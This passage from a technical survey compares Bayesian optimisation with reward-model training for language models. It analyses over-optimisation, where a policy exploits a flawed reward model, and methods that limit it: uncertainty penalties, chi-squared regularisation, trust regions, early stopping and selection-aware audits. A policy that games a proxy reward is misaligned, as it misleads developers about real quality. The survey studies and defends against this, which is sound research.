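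The experiment has an important advantage over most others on reward models because its tasks have correct answers. The true value is therefore whether the answer is right, not the score of a larger reward model. A policy with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 responses to each problem. The smaller network had learned only from responses to GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. MATH-500 contains harder maths, and BigBench-Hard contains reasoning tasks from other fields. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

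| Task | Reward only: best N → 512 | Penalty only: best N → 512 | Reward and penalty: best N → 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. It helped less on the other two tasks, and accuracy on BigBench-Hard still fell by 7.5 points. The fall from 17.3% to 1.7% without a penalty is among the most severe cases of over-optimisation measured by whether answers are actually correct.

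The middle column complicates the result. On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, the best strategy was to ignore the reward model and pick the most familiar response. Even on GSM8K, this came within a point of the combined score at N = 512. Much of the benefit therefore came from familiarity being a better guide to correctness than the reward model, which a penalty for uncertainty would not normally imply. In one example, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th place and raised a correct, properly formatted response from 976th to first. Part of the gain may therefore come from detecting badly formatted answers, which would be less useful for open-ended questions.

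The penalty's strength mattered but did not need precise tuning. With the penalty at 60% to 80% of the combined score, GSM8K accuracy at N = 512 stayed between 80% and 81%. A network trained to reproduce a random network's output, the standard choice when this error serves as a bonus, reached only 75% at best. Larger networks reproduced the reward model's representation more accurately but detected unusual responses less well, probably because they could reproduce those too. The lowest training error is therefore a poor criterion for choosing the detector.

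### The same generators with a bonus and with a penalty

Two methods by largely the same team allow a more direct comparison between rewarding and penalising uncertainty. Both fine-tune a pretrained diffusion model, which turns random noise into a design step by step, to produce designs with a high predicted value. SEIKO (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*) measures new designs in several rounds and adds an uncertainty bonus. BRAID (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*) has only a fixed dataset and subtracts an uncertainty penalty. In the versions that use an ensemble, SEIKO takes the highest of the members' predictions and BRAID takes the lowest.

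Their guarantees match the two bounds for single candidates. Let g(x) be an uncertainty estimate that is at least as large as the prediction error at every realistic design. SEIKO's average shortfall against any other generator is at most twice the average of g over the designs that its own generators produce. This goes down over the rounds as those designs receive measurements. BRAID's shortfall against a generator q is at most

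2√C · √(average of g² over the dataset's distribution),

where C is the largest ratio between the probability that q gives a design and the probability of that design in the dataset's distribution. Suppose that values run from 0 to 1, the typical g is 0.02, and q spreads its output evenly over the best 1% of that distribution. Then C is 100 and the shortfall is at most 0.4. If q produces designs that the dataset could never contain, C is infinite and the bound says nothing, although a version for models with more structure can still apply. (Both guarantees count a KL penalty as part of a generator's value.)

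SEIKO's experiments used four rounds, with 2,000 measurements in total for fluorescent proteins and 15,360 for images. The image "measurements" were scores from a model trained to predict how attractive people find an image.

| Method | Protein fluorescence | Image aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| All measurements before the search, no bonus | 3.66 | 7.22 |
| Four rounds, no bonus | 3.62 | 6.24 |
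| Four rounds, bonus from the last layer | 3.84 | 8.17 |
| Four rounds, bonus from an ensemble | 3.87 | 7.77 |

Without the bonus, collecting measurements in rounds was no better than collecting them all at the start, and for images it was worse. But this version also lacked a KL penalty that keeps each round's generator close to the previous one. The comparison therefore shows that the bonus and the penalty help when used together, but not how much of the improvement comes from the bonus.

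Uehara and colleagues tested BRAID on DNA sequences, RNA sequences and images. For the sequences, they withheld the best measurements and used a separate network to supply the true values. The penalised versions produced better designs than the same kind of training without a penalty. For images, the unpenalised generator's predicted score rose quickly, but many of its images no longer matched the prompt. BRAID also has a KL penalty, which keeps the generator to realistic designs. Uehara and colleagues explain that it still needs the uncertainty penalty because a realistic design can be unlike anything in the measured data. They chose settings such as the penalty's strength using a small number of new measurements, so the test was not fully offline.

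Both methods did better with the sign that the bounds support. But neither study tested the opposite sign, so the evidence for choosing a sign still comes mainly from the theory.

A later test shows that a bonus doesn't, on its own, keep images matched to their prompts. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reran SEIKO on the image task and also measured how well the images matched their prompts, using a network trained on human judgements. SEIKO scored 7.5 to 7.8 for aesthetics but between −1.1 and −1.7 for prompt matching. The paper's own method, which used the same bonus but trained the generator differently, scored 7.9 for aesthetics and about +1.1 for prompt matching. A method with a KL penalty and no bonus scored 6.6 and −1.35, so the bonus was not responsible for the poor matches.

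SEIKO received new measurements in every round, but only of the aesthetic score. A closed loop can correct errors in its estimates of the quantity it measures, but the generator's images lost a quality that nobody was measuring. In BRAID's image experiment, by contrast, an image without the requested object had a true value of zero.

### Optimism when labellers see the next responses

In most forms of online preference training, the current policy writes two responses, a labeller picks one, and the policy learns from the result. There is no bonus for exploring, so the only exploration comes from randomness in the policy's output. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can fail with only two possible responses. If the starting policy almost never produces the better one, the labeller may never see it. In the paper's example, there is a fixed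 positive probability that every policy stays at least 1/8 below the best achievable value for up to ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 6 rounds at β = 0.05, 260 at β = 0.02, and 134,000 at β = 0.01.

The XPO method adds one term to the loss of direct preference optimisation. In each round, labellers compare a response from the current policy with one from the starting policy. The extra term lowers the probability of the starting policy's responses, except where the comparisons favour them. This moves probability towards responses that labellers have not yet judged.

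Ordinary direct preference optimisation can also end up favouring a response that nobody has judged, which is a failure if the policy then goes to users. XPO does something similar on purpose, because a labeller will see the response in the next round.

Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, handle both situations with a single objective. They choose the reward model r that minimises

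L(r) − s · α · V(r),

where L(r) is the usual loss on the labelled comparisons, V(r) is the highest value that any policy could reach under the KL penalty if r were correct, and α sets the strength. The sign s is +1 if new comparisons will follow and −1 if they won't. Suppose two reward models fit the comparisons equally well, but one gives an unjudged response a high score and the other gives it a low score. With s = +1, the method adopts the first, and the policy tries the response and gets a label for it. With s = −1, it adopts the second, and the policy avoids the response.

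This method never computes a σ, which is useful because reliable uncertainty estimates are hard to get from a large network. It needs a fixed zero point for the rewards, because adding 10 to every score would raise V(r) by 10 without affecting L(r). Mei and colleagues therefore require the average reward over a chosen set of ordinary responses to be zero. When they rewrite the objective as a loss for the policy, the extra term pushes the policy away from those ordinary responses if s = +1 and, much like another KL penalty, towards them if s = −1.

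Under a linear reward model, the online version's average regret over T rounds shrinks roughly like 1/√T, as it does for the optimistic score in Bayesian optimisation. The offline version's loss shrinks like 1/√M, where M is the number of comparisons, if the comparisons cover good responses well enough. But the constants can be very large. The online bound contains the factor exp(2B + B/β), where B limits the size of the reward model's weights, and this factor is about 163,000 when B = 1 and β = 0.1. XPO's bound doesn't grow exponentially with 1/β, but it still grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Xie and colleagues attribute this growth to the Bradley-Terry model itself.

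Mei and colleagues tested their method on two small simulated problems, with 10 and 50 possible responses. The online version had slightly more regret than a method without a bonus during the first hundred rounds but less in the long run, as we would expect from a search that uses its early choices to gather information. The offline version came closer to the best policy than the same method without a penalty at every dataset size. Mei and colleagues also report better results on language-model tasks, using the optimistic version for summarisation and the pessimistic one for science questions. In a preliminary language-model experiment, XPO matched other online methods with considerably fewer comparisons.

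These results support using optimism to reduce the number of labels needed. They are weaker evidence about over-optimisation, because a policy that earns its bonus by producing unjudged responses is unsafe to release until those responses are labelled. XPO partly addresses this by returning the best policy from any round, which the developer can identify with validation data. Similarly, a chemist might explore with an optimistic score but recommend only a compound that she has measured.

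A developer who trains in repeated rounds could reward uncertainty when choosing which responses to send to labellers and penalise it when training the policy that users will receive. This would also suit preference-based training, where thousands of policy updates can pass between rounds of labelling. A bonus applied throughout those updates could move the policy far from the responses labellers have judged before anyone checks it, whereas Bayesian optimisation usually acts on a bonus only once before the next measurement.

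## Do search limits and early stopping carry over?

Researchers in both fields also limit the damage from a flawed model by restricting how far the search may go or by ending it early. In Bayesian optimisation, researchers can use measurements to tighten or loosen the restriction as the search proceeds, whereas developers who train a language model usually have to choose it in advance.

### A region that measurements resize

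Eriksson, Pearce and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization*, introduced TuRBO, short for trust region Bayesian optimisation. It confines the search to a box, called the trust region, and repeats these steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the measurements from this local search.
2. Choose candidates inside the box and measure them.
3. Count a candidate as a success if it beats the best point so far, and as a failure otherwise. The best point is always the centre of the box.
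4. Double the side length of the box after several successes in a row, and halve it after several failures in a row.
5. When the box becomes too small, discard it and start a new one.

*Comparison of High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization Algorithms on BBOB* (2023) lists typical settings for TuRBO. In a search space of width 1, the box's side length starts at 0.8 and doubles after three successes. TuRBO restarts when the side length falls below 0.5⁷, or about 0.008, so it discards a new box with no successes after seven halvings. The box is longer in directions where the surrogate predicts that the objective varies slowly. TuRBO can also run several boxes at once and send more measurements to the promising ones.

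Eriksson and colleagues were worried about too much exploration, because σ is large almost everywhere in a high-dimensional space. They weren't trying to stop the search from exploiting the surrogate's errors. On a robot-pushing task with 14 variables, TuRBO reached an average reward of about 9.4 after 2,000 measurements, while an earlier method had a published median of 8.3 after 30,000. *Large-Scale Bayesian Optimisation Using Uncertainty-Calibrated Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Trust Regions* (2026) points out one drawback, which is that independent local models don't combine into a consistent model of the whole space.

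Still, the same rule limits the harm from a bad surrogate. In the straight-line example, the true value is x − x²/4, and the line fitted between 0 and 1 keeps sloping upwards. The search starts at x = 1 and can move at most 0.4 at first. This limit doubles after each success and halves after each failure. Because the line slopes upwards, the search always measures the largest permitted x. It measures 1.4 and 2.2, which both succeed, then 3.8, 3.0, 2.6, 2.4 and 2.3, which all fail. After these seven measurements, the best design is x = 2.2, with a true value of 0.99 out of a possible 1.00. Plain ascent on the same line ended at −9.56. The surrogate was never refitted and is as wrong as before, but the measurements stopped the search from following it.

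### A limit chosen in advance

The KL penalty in preference-based training also has a centre, the starting policy π₀, and a strength, β. In the basic recipe, neither depends on the true value of the policy's current outputs.

In the example with response lengths, the true value of a response was z − cz², where z is its length in standard deviations from the average, and the reward model had learned only that longer is better. The best policy under a KL penalty moves the average length to 1/β, which changes the average true value by 1/β − c/β². This change is largest at β = 2c.

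| c | Correlation of reward and true value on ordinary responses | Gain at β = 0.2 | Best β | Gain at the best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | −2.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 |

The reward model looks good in all three rows, but the same β is ideal in the first and harmful in the third. The measurements used in a trust-region method would reveal the difference. Without them, the penalty only determines where the policy stops on a curve the developer can't see. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty had the same effect on true value as stopping early.

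Moving the centre without feedback is risky too. TuRBO moves its centre only to a point that looks good based on measurements. In some runs, Wolf and colleagues moved the centre to each round's policy, whether good or bad, and those runs never recovered.

Developers could copy TuRBO's rule by having people compare the current policy with the best earlier one, then loosening or tightening the penalty according to the result. But each check is expensive because small improvements take many comparisons to detect. If the new policy wins 52% of comparisons, it takes about 2,500 of them before its two-point lead over 50% is twice the standard error.

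### Why a small KL divergence can hide a large error

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), over the new policy's responses, and a logarithm grows slowly. The coverage coefficient C averages the ratio itself over the same responses. The table shows both for a policy that raises the probability of one response from q to 10% and shrinks all the others in proportion.

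| Original probability q | KL divergence | Coverage coefficient C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.14 | 1.8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.60 | 101 |
| 1 in a million | 1.06 | 10,001 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.52 | 1,000,001 |

Raising a one-in-a-million response to a probability of 10% adds about one unit of divergence, less than best-of-16 does. But a reward model's training data, drawn from π₀, will almost certainly not include that response. If the reward model overrates it by 10 points and is right about everything else, its mean squared error on responses from π₀ is 10²/1,000,000 = 0.0001, which no realistic test set would detect. Yet the new policy gives this response 10% of the time, so its average score is one point too high.

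C gives the right warning here. Write ε² for the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average size of its error on the new policy's responses is at most

√(C · ε²).

In the example, this is √(10,001 × 0.0001) = 1.0, almost exactly the real error. So C, unlike the KL divergence, measures how much of the accuracy on the old responses carries over to the new ones.

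### The chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, therefore penalise the chi-squared divergence, which is (C − 1)/2. Their method, χPO, changes one line of direct preference optimisation. Where the original loss uses log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], theirs uses the ratio plus its logarithm. This amounts to applying both a chi-squared and a KL penalty. (The KL part is there to make the derivation work.)

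For rewards between 0 and R, the best policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β). With the chi-squared term, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, the two limits are about 22,000 and 11.

Their illustration has four possible responses. With 100 comparisons, the starting policy produces A half the time, B and C 0.5% of the time each, and D otherwise. The true rewards are 0.5 for A, 1 for B, and 0 for C and D. There is a 13% chance that neither B nor C appears in any comparison. Training then can't distinguish the correct reward model from one that swaps the rewards of B and C. Suppose that it picks the wrong one:

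| Policy | Probability of A | Probability of C | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| KL penalty, best β (0.22) | 83% | 8% | 0.42 |
| Chi-squared and KL, β = 0.1 | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |
| Chi-squared and KL, best β (0.07) | 96% | 4% | 0.48 |

Nobody could have found B from these data, but A was well covered, so a good method should do nearly as well as always answering A. The KL policy at β = 0.1 does worse than the starting policy. With the two penalties at their best settings, the policies fall short of A's 0.5 by 0.08 and 0.02. Huang and colleagues show that the chi-squared shortfall shrinks far faster than the KL shortfall as the number of comparisons grows.

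Their general guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy. Leaving out constants, the shortfall is at most

√(C · ε²) + βC + ε²/β,

where C is now the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy. The βC term is the price of penalising a good policy for differing from π₀, and ε²/β is the over-optimisation that the penalty lets through. As with the pessimistic score, the data need to cover only the comparison policy well. For ordinary direct preference optimisation, known guarantees depend on the worst-covered policy it could produce.

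The best β is ε/√C. With ε = 0.05 and C = 4, that is 0.025, and each of the three terms is 0.1. If β is ten times too large or too small, the total rises from 0.3 to 1.1. Huang and colleagues say they don't know how to choose the best β from data, since C and the true value of the policies are unknown. The chi-squared penalty is a better measure of distance, but a developer still has to guess how much distance to allow. The guarantee also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a guarantee of this kind for arbitrary preferences.

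They tested the method by training a model with one billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won against a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | Chi-squared and KL | KL only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
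| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The chi-squared penalty is stronger at the same β, so the two limits in each row aren't equally strict. The two methods' best results, 56.5% and 55.8%, are too close to show which is better. The chi-squared penalty clearly has a wider range of acceptable settings, which is useful because developers can't calculate the right one. It doesn't entirely prevent over-optimisation, since the win rate at β = 0.05 still fell to 48% after four passes.

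### Can a cautious start make things worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, argue that a stricter limit can backfire when more training follows. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model by direct preference optimisation at three values of β, then optimised each version against the average score of three small reward models. The true value was accuracy on grade-school maths problems. To measure damage, they divided the proxy score and the accuracy by their starting values, then added up the amount by which the first ratio exceeded the second over the run. The damage was 31.1 at β = 0.31, 43.0 at β = 1.0 and 145.8 at β = 2.38.

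This is weak evidence, because three numbers come out in increasing order one time in six by chance. The gap was negative for most of the training, which by the paper's definition means the proxy had risen less than the accuracy, but the paper interprets it the other way round. At the lowest β the gap reached about −3 million, probably because the calculation divides by the starting score, which was close to zero. A larger β also strengthened the penalty in the second stage, so the runs differed in more than their starting points.

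Sahoo and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a cautious policy produces a narrow range of responses, which the reward models judge badly. But the randomness of the policies' output was nearly identical at all three settings, and in the derivation in their appendix it rises with β instead of falling. The most cautious policy's responses were also closer to the reward models' training data. The only measurement that fits the explanation is that the reward models disagreed slightly more about those responses. A limit during one stage of training may well fail to protect the next stage, which uses a different reward model, but a convincing test would need more settings and a damage measure that doesn't divide by a score near zero.

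### When to stop

In Bayesian optimisation, the usual reason to stop is that another measurement isn't worth making. Georgiou and colleagues call the choice of when to stop "still an open question". Most users fix a budget beforehand. Others stop when the best result hasn't improved for a set number of rounds, or when the expected improvement falls below a threshold.

Suppose that a chemist's best compound has a value of 0.78, that each extra 0.01 is worth £1,000, and that a test costs £500. The most promising candidate has μ = 0.68 and σ = 0.10. Its expected improvement is 0.0083, worth about £830, which is more than the cost of a test, so she should test it. If σ were 0.05, the expected improvement would be 0.0004, worth about £40, and she should stop. If her estimate of σ is too low, she will stop too soon, as some of Georgiou and colleagues' loops did. If she stops too late, she loses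 £500 on each extra test but keeps her best compound.

Searching a fixed reward model uses only computing time, so by this reasoning developers would have little reason to stop. They stop because the policy may be getting worse. To decide when, they need information about the reward model's error. The expected improvement doesn't provide it, because it is calculated from the fitted model, so an overrated response looks like an improvement.

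### A stopping rule from geometry

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive an early-stopping rule that uses one fact about the proxy's error. They consider small simulated worlds with finitely many states and actions, and describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's total reward is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards. Each reward function is therefore a direction in the space of frequencies, and the frequencies that policies can achieve fill a solid with flat faces. The angle between the proxy reward and the true reward is θ, ignoring any part of either that no policy can affect.

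A search that climbs the proxy as steeply as possible first moves in the proxy's direction. When it hits a face of the solid, it has to turn and move along that face, and each turn takes it further from the proxy's direction. If the proxy has length 1, a step at angle a to it gains cos a per unit of distance. The true reward's direction can differ from the proxy's by up to θ, so its angle to the step could be as large as a + θ. The true reward can fall exactly when a + θ exceeds 90°, which is equivalent to cos a < sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop before the first step whose proxy gain per unit of distance is below sin θ.

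For θ = 30°, sin θ is 0.5, and a search with three steps might look like this:

| Angle between step and proxy | Proxy gain per unit | True gain, worst case | True gain, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 50° | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| 70° | 0.34 | −0.17 | 0.77 |

The rule stops before the third step because that step could do harm, though it could also do a lot of good. Karwowski and colleagues prove that stopping there gives the best worst-case result along the path.

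They chose both rewards in their experiments, so they could calculate the angle. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of runs. The rule prevented every such drop, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The other runs had no drop to prevent, so stopping early could only lose reward.

The rule requires an upper limit on θ. If the limit is too high, the search stops sooner than necessary. If it is too low, the protection can fail completely. In the example, if the real angle were 50°, the second step could already do harm, and the rule would allow it. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward.

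This would be very hard for a language model. With a single prompt, cos θ is the correlation between the two rewards over every possible response, weighted equally. Almost all of these responses are nonsense that no policy would produce, so a reward model's accuracy on ordinary responses is very weak evidence about θ. The paper's suggestion to use the rule as a signal to collect more information about the true reward is more promising. The search would then pause for a measurement when the proxy stops being trustworthy, and its limit would work more like a trust region.

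### Choosing N

Best-of-N has one setting to get right. Khalaf and colleagues propose to find it by measuring true values once, before the system goes into use. Their method, HedgeTune, works as follows:

1. Score a sample of responses with the reward model and also with a trusted measure of true value, such as a larger reward model that would be too expensive for everyday use.
2. Replace each proxy score by its rank u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and record the true value r(u) at each rank.
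3. Find the N at which the expected true value of the winner stops rising.

The winner of N draws has rank u with density N·uᴺ⁻¹, so the third step means solving

∫ r(u) · (1 + N ln u) · uᴺ⁻¹ du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose responses between the 50th and 99th percentiles are good and all others are bad. The winner is good with probability 0.99ᴺ − 0.5ᴺ. This probability peaks at 93% for N = 6 and falls to 37% for N = 100.

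The calibration sample has to include responses from the part of the ranking where the reward model goes wrong. A sample of 100 responses has a 37% chance of containing none from the top 1%. If it contains none, the developer would conclude that the probability is 1 − 0.5ᴺ, which never falls, and would choose the largest N she could run. To use best-of-1,000 safely, she needs true values for a good number of responses from about the top 0.1%, so she has to score many thousands of responses with the reward model and evaluate the highest-scoring ones with the trusted measure. She should also check the whole curve, because the equation would have several solutions if the true value had more than one peak.

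Khalaf and colleagues apply the same idea to soft best-of-N, which picks one of the N responses at random with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). At λ = 0 the reward model has no effect, and for very large λ the method becomes ordinary best-of-N. They took 60,000 responses to one prompt and reversed the relation between score and true reward for the top 5%. With the best λ, soft best-of-N achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from N ≈ 50 onwards.

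Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain why N is hard to set. They bound the shortfall of best-of-N against any comparison policy by, up to constants,

C · log(1/ε)/N + √(N · ε²),

for rewards between 0 and 1. The first term falls with N because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second is the Cauchy-Schwarz bound again, since best-of-N never makes a response more than N times as likely as it was. (Its coverage coefficient is N²/(2N − 1), or about 500 for N = 1,000, where the KL divergence is only 5.9.) With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is smallest near N = 440, and if ε doubles, near N = 250. The right N therefore depends on the error, and it differs from prompt to prompt.

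Even with the ideal N, best-of-N can fall short by an amount proportional to ε^(2/3), while the smallest achievable shortfall is proportional to ε. For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, these are 0.01 and 0.001. Huang, Block and colleagues say this happens because increasing N both yields better responses and loosens the limit on the search.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two by applying a chi-squared penalty without training. It draws N responses, gives each a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative, and sets λ so that the average weight is 1. It then draws fresh responses and accepts each with probability proportional to its weight. For example, if 10% of responses score 0.9, 40% score 0.6 and 50% score 0.3, then at β = 0.1, λ is 0.46 and the weights are 4.4, 1.4 and 0. The method therefore returns a response scoring 0.9 in 44% of cases and one scoring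 0.6 in the other 56%.

If we add a worthless response that scores 1.0 and turns up once in 10,000 draws, its weight is 5.4. The method therefore returns it about 0.05% of the time, however large N is, whereas best-of-10,000 returns it 63% of the time.

The guarantee has the same three terms as the one for χPO, so the best β again depends on C and ε, which the developer doesn't know. On grade-school maths problems with an open reward model, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while the new method's rose and levelled off. If the new method's accuracy starts above the guaranteed level, it can still fall, but not below that level. A developer can therefore set N as high as her computing budget allows and use her few true measurements to choose β.

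## Can failure be predicted before the search is run?

The best N, the best β and the right moment to stop all depend on errors that a developer can't see in advance. Usually the only evidence available is the fitted model's accuracy on held-out data. For a surrogate, this is often R², the share of variation it explains. For a reward model, it is the percentage of labelled pairs ranked correctly. Either score can be high for a model that fails when a search optimises against it, although a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of best-of-N better than those of reinforcement learning.

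### Near-perfect accuracy and the worst possible choice

Ma and Zhao prove by example that a surrogate with a near-perfect R² can still lead the search to the worst choice. Half of the N candidates are worth 1 and the other half are worth 0. The surrogate predicts every value exactly, except that it scores one worthless candidate at 1.1. Its R² is 1 − 4 × 1.1²/N, which is 0.995 for N = 1,000 and 0.9995 for N = 10,000. The search still picks the overrated candidate. A test on 50 random candidates out of the 1,000 would miss the error 95% of the time.

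The search can also pick the best candidate when the surrogate's R² is very low. If two candidates have true values of 0 and 1 and the surrogate predicts 0 and 10, R² is −161, but the search still picks the better one.

The average size of a surrogate's errors is also not enough to predict whether the search will fail. Suppose one candidate out of 100 is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. A surrogate that is wrong by 0.2 on every candidate scores the good one at least 0.8 and the others at most 0.2, so the search succeeds. A surrogate whose only error is a score of 2 on one worthless candidate has the same mean squared error of 0.04, but the search picks that candidate and fails.

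### Order matters more than numerical error

A search for the highest score depends only on how the surrogate ranks the candidates. Ma and Zhao show that the search picks a candidate within ε of the best in every possible pool if and only if the surrogate never ranks a candidate above one whose true value is more than ε higher. A single such misranking makes the search fail in the pool that contains only those two candidates.

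Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, build a theory of offline optimisation on the same idea. Their ranking error is the probability that the surrogate fails to rank a random near-optimal design above a random worse one. Suppose that the true values of two such designs always differ by at least γ. If the surrogate misorders them, at least one of the two predictions must be wrong by γ/2 or more. It follows that

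ranking error ≤ (4/γ²) · (mean squared error on near-optimal designs + mean squared error on the others).

With γ = 0.1 and typical errors of 0.01 in both groups, the ranking error is at most 8%. With typical errors of 0.05, the bound is 200%, which is uninformative because the ranking error can't exceed 100% anyway.

Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend training the surrogate to rank designs. Their bound for this kind of training includes terms for ranking mistakes on the training data, the model's flexibility, the limited sample, and the mismatch between the training pairs and the pairs that matter, each of which contains a near-optimal design. They identify this mismatch as the main source of error and report that a method designed to reduce it beat twenty others. Their proof that ranking beats regression is less convincing, because their bound for regression has no mismatch term and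 its constant seems to assume that half of the training designs are near-optimal, which is rare in offline datasets.

Reward models already learn from rankings, but that doesn't remove the mismatch. In the straight-line example, the true value rises until x = 2, so the fitted line ranks every pair in the data correctly, but it ranks every pair beyond x = 2 the wrong way round. Its ranking accuracy on held-out data would be 100%, yet gradient ascent on it still went far past the optimum.

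### Auditing what the search selects

Ma and Zhao's selection-aware audit tests a surrogate in the way the search will use it:

1. Draw a pool of N candidates from the source that the search will use.
2. Let the surrogate pick the candidate with the highest prediction.
3. Measure only that candidate, and record a failure if the prediction was too high by more than a chosen tolerance.
4. Repeat with a fresh pool.

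After about 300 rounds without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. The number of rounds needed doesn't depend on N. Auditing random candidates takes roughly N times as many measurements for the same confidence, because each pool has N chances to contain an overrated candidate and the search may pick one whenever it is there. For N = 100, she would have to show that fewer than about one candidate in 10,000 is overrated, which takes about 30,000 measurements.

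In the earlier example, where 1% of candidates are flawed, a random measurement finds a flawed one 1% of the time. With pools of 1,000, the audit would find a flawed candidate in 34% of rounds.

Random audits can also mislead in either direction. Ma and Zhao fitted two linear surrogates with the same recipe for the same task, and these overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates. With pools of 1,000, one surrogate never overrated its chosen candidate and the other always did. The results differed because the surrogates' errors were in different places, which a random sample doesn't reveal.

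Ma and Zhao used a version with two measurements per round to predict how well a search would do. It compares the surrogate's choice with one fresh random candidate and counts how often the fresh one is clearly better. They tried it on 432 fitted surrogates for three design problems: tuning two kinds of machine-learning model and choosing among 15,625 neural-network architectures. They knew the true value of every candidate, so they could calculate exactly how much each search lost. The table shows the rank correlation of each diagnostic with that loss for pools of 100.

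| Task | Surrogate's training data | Audit, 120 rounds | Share of random pairs misordered | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning gradient boosting | Representative | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Tuning gradient boosting | Worse half only | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Tuning a support-vector classifier | Representative | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Tuning a support-vector classifier | Worse half only | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
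| Choosing an architecture | Representative | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Choosing an architecture | Worse half only | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

Some of the audit's advantage is unsurprising, since the audit is a small simulation of the search. The more useful result is that R² worked tolerably well on one task and was close to useless on another, and R² alone doesn't show which case applies.

The column for random pairs matters for reward models because their accuracy is usually measured this way. This measure can miss errors that involve two rare candidates. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is excellent, another one in 1,000 is worthless but has the highest score, and the rest are mediocre. Only about two in a million random pairs contain both, but 40% of pools of 1,000 do, and the search then picks the worthless one.

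The small audit can show that the chosen candidates are not overrated, or that their true values usually exceed some floor, but not that they are close to the best in the pool. Ma and Zhao prove that any audit that guarantees closeness to the best needs at least on the order of N/δ measurements, where δ is the permitted failure rate. In one of their simulations, with N = 100 and δ = 10%, this took at least 5,990 measurements, compared with about 250 for the weaker guarantees.

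An audit also applies to only one fitted model and one source of candidates, so it no longer holds if the model is retrained or if the candidates or the objective drift. In theory, a change in the source that shifts some probabilities by one percentage point is enough to make the guarantee for N = 100 worthless. The guarantee weakened more slowly in Ma and Zhao's tests. They certified minimum values that at most 20% of choices should fall below, then mixed more and more weak architectures into the candidates. At the largest shift, up to 27% of choices fell below the minimum, and a new audit brought that rate back under 20% in all 48 cases.

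Best-of-N leaves the language model unchanged, so one audit of its responses can cover many searches on similar prompts. Reinforcement learning changes the language model at every update, so an audit of its responses from before training doesn't cover those it produces later. Developers would have to repeat the audit during training.

Ma and Zhao tested a warning sign that needs no new measurements. They checked how far each surrogate's highest prediction exceeded the highest value in its training data. This identified almost perfectly which of 60 linear surrogates would fail. It didn't work for 60 surrogates built from decision trees, though only seven of those failed.

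### Do benchmark scores predict results for language models?

The most direct test of a reward model is to train a language model against it and measure how good the trained model is. Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) consider this too expensive for routine use, so in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* they predict the trained model's quality from cheaper tests of human preference and factual correctness. Most benchmarks are simpler and report how often a reward model scores the better response higher.

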